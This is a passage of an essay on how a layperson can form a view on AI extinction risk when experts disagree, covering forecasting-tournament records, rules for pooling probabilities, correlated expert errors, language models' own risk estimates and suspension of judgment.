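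By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall. They differed more on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

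| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. If they were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models was behind all four, and if they count as one surprise, that ratio falls to about 2.5.

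The experts may also have done better on AI because they tended to expect technology to advance quickly. The same tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Why accuracy about AI progress is weak evidence about extinction

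The institute checked whether participants who had made better short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. A layperson who chose the most accurate forecasters would therefore still find them disagreeing about extinction.

The short-run questions were also a limited test of skill. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Success on such questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast an event with no precedent.

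Superforecasters and experts also disagree about what would happen after AI reached human level or transformed the world, which the benchmark results do not test. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AI would reach one of these points by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose from about 0.2% to 1%. Even if they corrected their views on AI progress, they would probably still give a much lower figure than the experts' 3%.

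Failed forecasts can still discredit an estimate that depended on them. One superforecaster who took part said that many of the others suspected recent progress was only hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. If someone put extinction risk at 0.1% because they thought AI would remain weak for decades, a layperson now has a reason to discount that estimate. This reason does not apply to the same estimate from someone who gave it because they expected people to control even very capable AI.

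More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The answer will be further evidence about who judges AI progress well, but not direct evidence about who is right about extinction.

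### Can the public judge between experts?

Watson thinks credentials and track records work well enough for choosing an accountant or a carpenter, when the stakes are usually low, but become less reliable as the stakes rise. People can also fake the signs of expertise. Watson concludes that when real experts disagree about a question within their field, their opinions cancel each other out and the public should suspend judgment.

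Watson's main example is the COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 12 to 15, which official advisers in Britain declined to recommend and an American health agency endorsed. Even if the American agency had been humble, honest and open, and the British advisers had been none of these, the public would have had no good reason to conclude that the vaccine was safe. People also could not have settled the disagreement by consulting non-experts who opposed vaccines, because only an expert's opinion can offset another expert's.

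Watson also describes the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell planned to sink in the North Sea in 1995. Environmental groups objected, with support from some academics, and Shell dismantled it on land instead. A later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, whom Watson is answering, give the public a larger role. They argue that agreement among experts is a fragile basis for authority, because money, reputation and pressure to conform can produce a majority. Ordinary people also have to live with the consequences of expert advice. In their view, experts earn trust by being humble, honest and transparent, which includes admitting uncertainty and disagreement. Anderson also thinks that citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, often with little more than an internet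 search.

Levy replies that using Goldman's criteria well takes expertise that novices lack. A novice would have to know which past predictions are relevant and how far a source of funding distorts a field. People on both sides of a public dispute already look at credentials, but each side accepts those from institutions it already trusts. Levy concludes that the criteria can help people whose trust is well placed extend it to new experts, but cannot help someone who does not yet know whom to trust.

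Watson and Levy make a strong case against expecting laypeople to pick the best of several real experts, but their case against using the criteria to rule people out is weaker. Someone who knows nothing about AI can still notice that a supposed expert has no relevant training, has faked results or has repeatedly made confident predictions that failed. These checks can rule out impostors, but not the four researchers in the example, who are all genuine experts.

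Watson suggests that laypeople build relationships with experts in neighbouring fields, who can help them decide whom to trust. A friend who designs computer chips, for example, may know which AI researchers other engineers take seriously. But the layperson has to trust the friend's judgment, and the friend may not be able to explain why two Turing Award winners disagree with the third.

### Choosing the expert who agrees with you

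Some people may choose an expert because they like the answer, and justify the choice afterwards. Watson cites evidence that political loyalties affect trust in experts. In the early 1970s, American conservatives were more likely than liberals or moderates to express great confidence in science, but by 2010 they were the least likely. British consumers became much less confident in a genetically modified food when they heard that their government considered it safe.

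There are several criteria for choosing an expert, and they favor different people, so it is easy to start with a conclusion and then pick an expert who supports it. Someone who is worried about AI can cite Hinton's achievements and dismiss superforecasters as amateurs, while someone who isn't worried can cite the superforecasters' record and dismiss Hinton as an engineer speaking outside his field. Both reasons are respectable, so both people may fail to notice that they chose the conclusion first.

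Suppose two laypeople start with extinction estimates of 2% and 60%, and each adopts the expert estimate closest to their own in odds, ending at 5% and 70%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 74 before and still differ by a factor of 44, but each can now say that an expert agrees with them. Preemption forbids choosing an expert this way, but people who do it may sincerely believe they are following the rule.

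A layperson can guard against choosing an expert for their conclusion by settling on a criterion before looking at the estimates. If they have already seen the estimates, they can imagine that the expert had given the opposite answer. For example, someone who ignores a company researcher's estimate of 0.1% because of a conflict of interest should ask whether they would also have ignored an estimate of 70% from the same person.

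### How much depends on the choice

The Forecasting Research Institute's studies show how much the answer depends on which group a layperson chooses to believe. The highest figure below comes from the institute's adversarial collaboration, a follow-up to the tournament. That figure covers existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent collapse of civilisation, while the other three cover extinction only.

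| Group chosen | Reason for choosing it | Median AI risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters best at predicting others' forecasts | Good judgment of other people's views | 0.088% |
| All superforecasters in the tournament | Record of accurate short-range forecasts | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Knowledge of AI | 3% |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up | Knowledge of AI risk | 20% |

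A layperson could defend any of these choices, yet the odds at the top and bottom differ by a factor of nearly 300.

The same can happen with the four researchers. Their credentials are equal, but suppose the one who says 0.1% has the best general forecasting record, the one who says 5% has no financial stake in AI, the one who says 20% gave up a well-paid job to speak out, and the one who says 70% best predicted recent AI progress. Each researcher ranks first on a different criterion, so the layperson's answer depends on which criterion they think matters most.

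A layperson who decides that the general forecasting record matters most might be 40% confident that the researcher whose estimate is 0.1% is the best placed of the four, and 20% confident in each of the others. Choosing that researcher means adopting 0.1%, even though the layperson thinks someone else is probably better placed. The accuracy-first model recommends weighting each estimate by these probabilities, which gives about 19%. Even if the layperson were 99% confident in that researcher and divided the remaining 1% equally among the others, the weighted figure would be about 0.4%, four times the researcher's own estimate.

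## Combining the estimates into one number

A layperson who can't settle on one researcher can pool all four estimates. Pooling still requires choosing a rule, and in the four-expert example the most common rules give answers as far apart as 7% and 24%.

### Three rules

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ) / n

The four estimates add up to 95.1%, so their mean is 23.8%.

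The median is the middle estimate. With four estimates, two are in the middle, here 5% and 20%, and by convention the median is halfway between them, at 12.5%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

The researchers' odds are about 0.001, 0.053, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is about 0.000031, and its fourth root is about 0.074, which corresponds to a probability of 6.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. A tenfold change in any one researcher's odds therefore always changes the result by the same factor, even when the change is between two very small probabilities.

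The rules react differently when the estimates change:

| Estimates pooled | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 23.8% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Lowest falls to 0.0001% | 23.8% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Highest rises to 99% | 31.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Lowest left out | 31.7% | 20% | 23.8% |
| Highest left out | 8.4% | 5% | 2.3% |

The mean is almost the same whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a million. It depends mostly on the highest estimate, since the researcher's 70% contributes 17.5 of the 23.8 percentage points. The geometric rule responds strongly to any estimate close to 0% or 100%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer estimates are, but it can jump when someone joins or leaves the group.

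When no estimate is near 0% or 100%, the mean and the geometric rule hardly differ. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The mean is 50% and the geometric result is 49%.

The geometric rule breaks down when anyone gives an estimate of exactly zero. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so one person who says 0% makes the combined estimate 0% regardless of the other estimates, and if another person says 100%, the rule gives no answer. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore define the rule only for people who give every possible outcome some chance. But seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and any one of them would have made the combined estimate zero. Some of them may have meant only that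 the risk was too small to bother with. An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but as the table shows, the result depends heavily on whether that number is 0.1% or 0.0001%.

### The formal case for each rule

Statisticians have argued for decades about rules for combining probability estimates. By 1986 there was enough work on them for Genest and Zidek to publish a critique and annotated bibliography, *Combining Probability Distributions*. Much of the research since then has been about which rules satisfy requirements that seem reasonable in themselves.

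The mean gives the same total no matter how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose two researchers both put extinction risk at 20%. One assigns 18% to AI systems escaping control and 2% to people misusing them, and the other reverses those figures. The mean gives each cause 10%, so the total is still 20%. The geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each of the three outcomes (the two causes and no extinction), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. It gives each cause about 6.5%, for a total of 13%, although both researchers said 20%.

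Dietrich and List report a theorem that, when a question has more than two possible outcomes, weighted means are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of each event depend solely on the estimates for that event. The median fails because its results may not add up to 100%. If three researchers each give 60% to a different one of three outcomes and 20% to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 20%, for a total of only 60%.

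This is an advantage for a survey with many categories. It matters less to a layperson with a single yes-or-no question, who can apply the geometric rule to just two outcomes, "extinction" and "no extinction".

One advantage of the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether a layperson combines the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all four researchers learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and their estimates become about 1%, 34%, 71% and 96%. The mean of these is 51%. But if the layperson averages the old estimates first, getting 23.8%, and then multiplies those odds by ten, the result is 76%. With the geometric rule, the layperson gets 43% in either order. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain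 technical conditions, no other rule has this property.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts heavily against the mean. They describe two equally expert people at the races, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won the day before, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. The newspaper then reports that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so it would be odd to keep giving them equal weight.

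The same reasoning removes the discrepancy between 51% and 76%. Suppose the new evidence had a 50% chance of turning up if AI will cause extinction and a 5% chance if it will not. Beforehand, the researcher at 70% would have given the evidence about a 37% chance of turning up, and the researcher at 0.1% only 5%. If the layperson now weights the researchers in proportion to these probabilities, the researcher at 70% gets 58% of the weight and the one at 0.1% gets 8%. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 76%. So a layperson can use the mean consistently, provided they adjust the weights this way each time new evidence arrives.

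Elkin and Pettigrew note that a rule for combining probabilities can have all three of the following properties only if it copies one person's opinions. If everyone gives an event the same probability, the rule keeps that probability. The combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give that event. The result is also the same whether shared evidence is taken into account before or after the estimates are combined.

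Another fault of both the mean and the geometric rule is that pooling experts' totals can give a different answer from pooling their estimates for each step. Suppose two researchers think extinction would take two unrelated failures, one technical and one political. One puts the chances of these failures at 90% and 10%, and the other at 10% and 90%, so both put extinction risk at 9%. Pooling their totals gives 9%, but pooling their estimates for each failure gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. Dietrich and List question whether a pool must always preserve such judgments of independence, since some are accidental. But a layperson should be wary of averaging experts step by step, because this may produce a total that they all reject.

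### Which rule is more accurate?

A layperson might care less about these properties than about being close to the truth. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the mean's advantage here with a local official who knows nothing about a housing project and telephones several experts. If the official measures error by the Brier score and the experts disagree, adopting the mean of their estimates always gives a lower error than picking an expert at random would give on average.

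In the four-expert example, picking one expert at random gives an average penalty of 0.133 if humanity survives and 0.658 if it does not. The mean's penalties are 0.057 and 0.581, about 0.077 lower in each case. The geometric result has a penalty of only 0.005 if humanity survives, but 0.866 if it does not, which is worse than a random pick.

The guarantee depends on the score used. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, and under it the geometric rule also beats picking an estimate at random, whatever the outcome. Someone who thinks the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters has a reason to prefer both the logarithmic score and the geometric rule.

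Each rule also suits a different explanation of why experts disagree. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and can't tell which to trust. If one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is the mean, 5.5%. If instead both have misread the same evidence by some random factor, one too high and the other too low, averaging the logarithms of the odds cancels some of the error, and the geometric result of about 3% is more sensible.

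In an analysis of 847 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the alternatives. Its average Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Part of that advantage may come from forecasters being too cautious and staying too close to 50%. The geometric mean of odds usually gives results further from 50% than the mean does, so it would look better with any group that was too cautious in this way.

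None of this is decisive for extinction risk, but the arithmetic mean suits a layperson slightly better, because their main difficulty is knowing whom to trust. The geometric result also relies on the sceptic's 0.1% being meaningfully different from 1% or 0.01%, and nobody has a track record of reliably making such distinctions about unprecedented events.

### Unequal weights and extremizing

A layperson who trusts some researchers more than others can give their estimates more weight, as long as the weights add up to 1. The weighted mean multiplies each estimate by its weight before adding, and the weighted geometric rule raises each person's odds to the power of their weight. If the researcher at 0.1% gets 40% of the weight and the others get 20% each, the mean is 19.0% and the geometric result is 3.0%. If the researcher at 70% gets the 40% instead, the results are 33.0% and 12.9%.

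Dietrich and List warn that a weighted average of experts' probabilities can produce probabilities that don't add up if the weights change from event to event. A reader might naturally change them, trusting an engineer more on whether people will lose control of AI and a disaster specialist more on whether anyone would survive.

Weighting the forecasts well can help more than choosing a good rule for combining them. In the Metaculus analysis, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric rule. But a layperson has no comparable guide to who is best at predicting extinction.

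Some forecasters also extremize the pooled result, pushing it further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. This might help when, for example, several climate experts each start from a low probability and reach 90% because of different private evidence. Dietrich and List argue that the experts' combined evidence then supports more than 90%, so an average would be too cautious.

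Satopää and colleagues tested this on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the extremized geometric rule did best. But they chose the power after seeing the outcomes, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the geometric rule slightly worse, while a power of 1.5 improved it on a more recent set. Extremizing works when forecasters have different information and are too cautious, and the right power depends on how cautious they are. There is much less reason to use it when they have all read the same papers.

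For extinction risk, it is unclear even whether this adjustment should raise or lower the estimate, because that depends on where the experts started, which an outsider rarely knows. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the geometric result from 6.9% to 2.0%, because 6.9% is below 50%. But if the researchers all started at 2%, the evidence has raised their estimates on balance, and strengthening that shift by the same power gives 12.5%.

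### Should the layperson's own guess count?

On preemption, the layperson pools the four researchers' estimates and leaves out the 2% guess. On the total-evidence view, the guess can go in as a fifth estimate. Even if it gets as much weight as each researcher's, which is generous, the result changes less than one might expect:

| Rule | Researchers only | With the layperson's 2% as an equal fifth |
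|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| Median | 12.5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Adding the guess divides the odds by about 1.3 under either the mean or the geometric rule, and by 2.7 under the median. Switching from the mean to the geometric rule divides them by 4.2. So the choice of rule may separate two laypeople's estimates more than a disagreement about deference does.

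This depends on how much weight the layperson's guess receives and how extreme it is. Giving it half the total weight lowers the mean from 23.8% to 12.9% and the geometric result from 6.9% to 3.8%. If the guess were one in a million, adding it as a fifth estimate with equal weight would cut the geometric result to 0.8%. Under the geometric rule, the dispute about deference therefore matters most for people with very confident opinions, the people defenders of preemption most want to restrain.

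Preemption also faces the inconsistency described earlier, between adopting any single expert's number and averaging when experts differ. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves the inconsistency for weighted means, and Wroński and Gyenis's *how to serve two epistemic masters* (2024) extends the result to a larger class of rules. One way out that Wroński and Gyenis explore is to trust the experts imperfectly, no longer deferring completely to either. A defender of the total-evidence view can easily accept this, since that view never called for complete deference to an adviser, but a defender of preemption would be making a real concession.

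### Do numbers count?

Suppose six more researchers say 70%, but only because they copied the researcher who already said it. The layperson has learned nothing new about AI, yet the mean of all ten estimates is now 52%, the geometric result is 37% and the median is 70%.

Goldman argues that a follower who would repeat whatever a guru said adds no evidence, because the follower is just as likely to repeat a claim if it is false as if it is true. Followers count only if they have some ability of their own to tell truth from error and would have spoken up if the guru had been wrong.

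David Coady replies that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. If many competent physicists rely on one colleague's calculation, their choice is evidence that the colleague is reliable, even if none of them has checked the result. Lackey, in separate work on dependent beliefs, argues that people who rely on a source usually watch for signs of dishonesty or confusion, and would stop relying on it if they saw them.

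These replies show that a follower's opinion can be worth something, but not that it is worth as much as an independent one. A formula from statistics gives a sense of the difference. If the errors of n equally accurate people have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four researchers count as 1.6 independent ones. A hundred count as just under two, and the total would stay below two even if the layperson asked thousands more.

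Nobody has measured this correlation for extinction risk, but there are reasons to think it is substantial. AI researchers learn from the same textbooks, read the same papers and often work for the same few companies. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have all worked at Anthropic, so their shared alarm is weaker evidence than the same alarm from three people who had never met. Sceptics who trained in the same departments may share blind spots too. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

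Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Elkin and Pettigrew describe three people who guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, when it actually weighs 91. Their average of about 96 is better than a random pick among them, but it is still too high because all three guesses were.

The layperson also has no standard rule for combining estimates from experts whose information partly overlaps. Dietrich and List justify the geometric rule for people who have the same information. For people whose information is entirely separate, they justify multiplying the odds without taking a root, with a correction for the common starting point. Baccelli and Stewart find special conditions in which a full Bayesian treatment agrees with the geometric rule. AI researchers share most of their information but not all of it, and Dietrich and List say that neither the geometric rule nor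 multiplication is justified in such cases.

### 241 answers from language models

A large number of answers can be worth little, as a November 2026 study shows. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

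The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question varied five times as much, with the middle 90% falling between 0% and 70%.

The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' training choices. If the 241 answers were independent measurements, they vary so little that they would estimate the risk to within about half a percentage point.

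Some of the results are harder to explain as models echoing their training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models also agreed more closely. Kauk allows that this could reflect some growing knowledge of their own abilities, but the newer models may simply share more training data.

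If a layperson averaged the 241 models' estimates with the four researchers' estimates, the mean would be 10.4%, and the researchers would barely affect it. A smaller but more likely mistake is to read a few experts' estimates, ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and treat its answer of "about 10%" as independent confirmation, when that answer may derive partly from the same experts.

### Who gets a vote, and who can defend the result

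A pooled estimate depends on who is polled. Adding a fifth researcher who says 70% has the same effect as doubling the weight of the researcher who already does, and raises the mean to 33.0%. Adding one who says 0.1% would lower it to 19.0%. Whoever chooses whom to poll is therefore setting the weights, often without noticing. A poll at an AI safety summit and a poll of superforecasters would give very different pooled estimates, even if both used the same rule to combine the answers.

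A layperson can choose which experts to count before seeing their estimates, which at least keeps them from picking a group for its answer. They can also give one vote to each school of thought rather than to each person, so that a camp's size doesn't affect the result. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps had medians of 0.12% and 20%. Weighting them equally gives 10% using the mean of the probabilities, or 1.7% using the geometric mean of the odds. But someone still has to decide which camps deserve a vote. Choosing a single expert doesn't avoid this problem, because it gives everyone else a weight of zero.

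The other complaint is that none of the four researchers believes the pooled estimate of 23.8%, and none could explain why the risk should be that high or that low. Lackey holds that an expert who asserts something must be able to answer questions about it, and no expert here can do that for the pooled estimate.

Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which every member of a group is supposed to accept as their own opinion, from a compromise, which members use only when they speak or act for the group. A pool of the four researchers' estimates is not a consensus, but it might be an acceptable compromise. Under Elkin and Pettigrew's test, a pooled opinion fails if every member would expect the same alternative to be more accurate. For a single yes-or-no question, any number between the lowest and highest estimates passes, including 6.9% and 23.8%. The layperson at 2% reached 78% earlier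 by multiplying odds. That figure fails because all four researchers would expect 70% to be more accurate.

Elkin and Pettigrew add that the test matters when a group must stand behind its number, but not when an individual is forming an opinion. A layperson can give a good reason for their own credence, which is that four qualified people disagree and nothing marks out one of them as more reliable. Similarly, someone with two train timetables can be 50% confident that the train leaves at noon, even though one timetable lists a noon departure and the other doesn't.

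That defence justifies having the number, but a layperson who reports only the mean leaves out the disagreement behind it. Four researchers who all said 23.8% would produce the same mean as the four in the example, even though the odds at the highest estimate in the example were thousands of times those at the lowest.

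## Suspending judgment

A layperson who suspends judgment declines to take a view, which may seem more honest than reporting an average of the experts' estimates. But philosophers disagree about what suspending judgment is, and they have mostly discussed it for yes-or-no questions, whereas AI experts disagree about a probability.

### What suspension is

Suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief, since someone who has never heard of AI has not suspended judgment about it.

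Friedman (2024) argues in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* that suspending judgment means taking an attitude towards a question, not a claim. English grammar supports this. You can believe that AI will cause extinction, but you can only suspend judgment about whether it will. You can also suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of without having heard of every substance it might contain. Friedman compares suspension to curiosity. People who suspend judgment have at least a mild interest in the answer, even if they never look for it. If they lost all interest, they would return to the state they were in before they considered the question.

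In *Being Neutral*, McGrath thinks that "suspending judgment" is used for two different things. Suspending judgment, for McGrath, is putting it off until later or until conditions improve. If you have suspicious spots on your skin and a conclusive test result is due in a few days, you have a good reason to wait, even if your present evidence suggests the spots are harmless. Agnosticism is a middling degree of confidence, too low for belief and too high for disbelief. An American who doesn't care which of two English football teams has the better goalkeeper can be agnostic about it without planning to return to the question.

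On McGrath's account, a layperson who expects better evidence has a reason to suspend judgment about extinction, and one who expects none can still be agnostic. On Friedman's account, either can suspend judgment, as long as they care about the answer.

### Suspending judgment about a probability

"Will AI cause human extinction?" and "How probable is it?" are different questions, and a layperson can answer one while suspending judgment on the other. Advice to suspend judgment could therefore mean having no belief either way, assigning no probability at all, or assigning a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

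You can suspend judgment about extinction and still have a precise credence, such as the 7% that the geometric rule gives. A credence that low need not count as believing that extinction will not happen, according to an argument by Friedman that del Rio (2022) endorses in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*. Suppose you have no evidence about ten unrelated claims, and you suspend judgment on each with a credence of 50%. You also have no evidence about whether all ten are true, so you may suspend judgment on that too, although its probability is only about 0.1%. Adding more claims lowers the probability further, so suspending judgment seems compatible with any credence above zero.

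This form of suspension asks very little of the layperson, and it leaves the disagreement about the probability untouched.

Having no credence at all is more demanding. McGrath describes a juror who is told to wait for all the evidence and does so by putting the defendant's guilt out of mind. This juror perhaps has no degree of confidence in it. Adam Elga's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the idea more appealing. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unfounded.

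But most people would rather bet on humanity surviving the next week than on a coin landing heads, which suggests they have some confidence in survival. McGrath allows that a willingness to bet may show only what opinion someone would form if they considered the question. Even so, a layperson who must decide whether to support a safety law has to consider the question, just as the juror eventually has to vote.

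An imprecise credence is a range or set of probabilities, here 0.1% to 70%. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. The layperson has a definite view only where all the members agree. The layperson thinks extinction is more likely than a one-in-10,000 accident and less likely than drawing a white ball from a bag of four white balls and one red, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six.

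The range shows the disagreement that an average hides, but not how much evidence the range is based on. A layperson who knew almost nothing might have the same range as one who had studied a lot of conflicting evidence. The range also depends only on the highest and lowest estimates. Adding ten researchers at 5% would leave it unchanged, while adding one at 95% would extend it by 25 percentage points.

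### The argument from a tie

The case for suspending judgment is that the layperson has no evidence that any of the four researchers is more reliable than the others. Their credentials, interests and track records don't favor any one of them. Choosing one researcher's number would be arbitrary, so the layperson should not adopt any of them.

An obvious reply is that equal weights favour nobody and give 23.8%. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes urns that help explain what a defender of suspension could say. One urn contains fifty black marbles and fifty white ones, so your credence in drawing black should be 50%. Another contains black and white marbles in unknown proportions. You could say 50% again, because you have no reason to expect one colour more than the other, but you would be acting as if you had information you lack. If you don't even know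 which colours are in the urn, equal weights on "black" and "not black" give 50%, while equal weights on the eleven basic colour words in English give one in eleven.

A layperson who can't tell which researcher is the most accurate doesn't thereby know that each has a one-in-four chance of being so. Their position is closer to facing the second urn than the first, whose contents are known. This is a good reason to doubt that 23.8% is the only reasonable credence, but it doesn't show that adopting it would be a mistake.

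Preemptionists, who hold that expert opinion replaces a layperson's own, can justify suspending judgment. They can argue that the researchers' opinions replace the layperson's 2% guess and then cancel one another, which leaves no support for any answer. This argument works well for yes-or-no verdicts, but probabilities don't cancel so neatly. Grundmann, a preemptionist, recommends the midpoint between two peers' probabilities in some cases. To justify a range instead of a single number, preemptionists must add that the four researchers' estimates don't favor any point between them.

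The total-evidence view leads people to suspend judgment less often. Thomas Kelly, who defends it, thinks that when two friends disagree over a restaurant bill, the one who calculated correctly still has better support for their answer, because the correct arithmetic remains part of their evidence.

The layperson is more like a waiter who overhears the friends but hasn't seen the bill. The waiter has not done the arithmetic, so Kelly's reason for standing firm does not apply. Wang points out in *The Total Evidence View as a Case for Conciliationism* that such a disagreement also gives impartial observers reason not to rely on either answer until someone rechecks it.

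On the total-evidence view, a layperson should suspend judgment if expert opinion is evenly balanced and the layperson's own evidence is negligible, but not if that evidence is strong. In one of Grundmann's examples, witnesses give a jury conflicting accounts of where a defendant was, and then the prosecution produces conclusive DNA evidence. The jury should follow the DNA evidence even if the witnesses are evenly split. A layperson's guess about AI is much weaker evidence, but if they think it is worth something, then on the total-evidence view they should move back towards 2%.

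### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The argument for suspending judgment when experts are tied assumes that each expert's estimate deserves some weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that any estimate does.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit the earth, because they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

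Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot show that someone estimates very small risks well. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Being 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So someone could spend a lifetime reporting one-in-a-million risks as 1% without anyone noticing.

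They suspect that the published estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Unsure forecasters also do better to err upwards, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, used their argument against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign".

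The point about track records is strongest for tiny probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts required by Narayanan and Kapoor's formula falls from a hundred million to several hundred if the second forecaster never goes below 20%. A track record could therefore reveal that someone habitually gave 20% to very rare events, though it would not show whether they made the same mistake about extinction. The difficulty of judging forecasters by their records makes it hard to choose between 0.1% and one in a million, but it matters less when choosing between 0.1% and 70%.

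Their conclusion is also limited to public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to them, and that a guess is not a justification. They don't object in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A layperson could accept this argument and still assign a probability to extinction.

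A reader who commented on the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

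Replacing numbers with words may not help either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered a 15% estimate techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Without the numbers, they and Khan might have seemed to agree.

If the estimates are guesses, the layperson has no reason to treat the risk as low. The range should widen, since the true risk could then be below 0.1% or above 70%.

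### Acting on a range

Suppose a precaution sacrifices 1 unit of value and would certainly avert a loss of 100 units. It is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%, because 1% of 100 is 1. The layperson's range runs from 0.1% to 70%, so the precaution is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others.

| Risk of extinction | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution |
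|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 1 |
| 70% | 70 | 1 |

Under a worst-case rule, the layperson should choose the option with the lowest maximum expected loss across the range. The maximum is 70 without the precaution and 1 with it, so the layperson should take the precaution.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a more permissive rule, under which you may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best at 0.1%, and taking the precaution is best at 5%, 20% and 70%, so the rule allows either.

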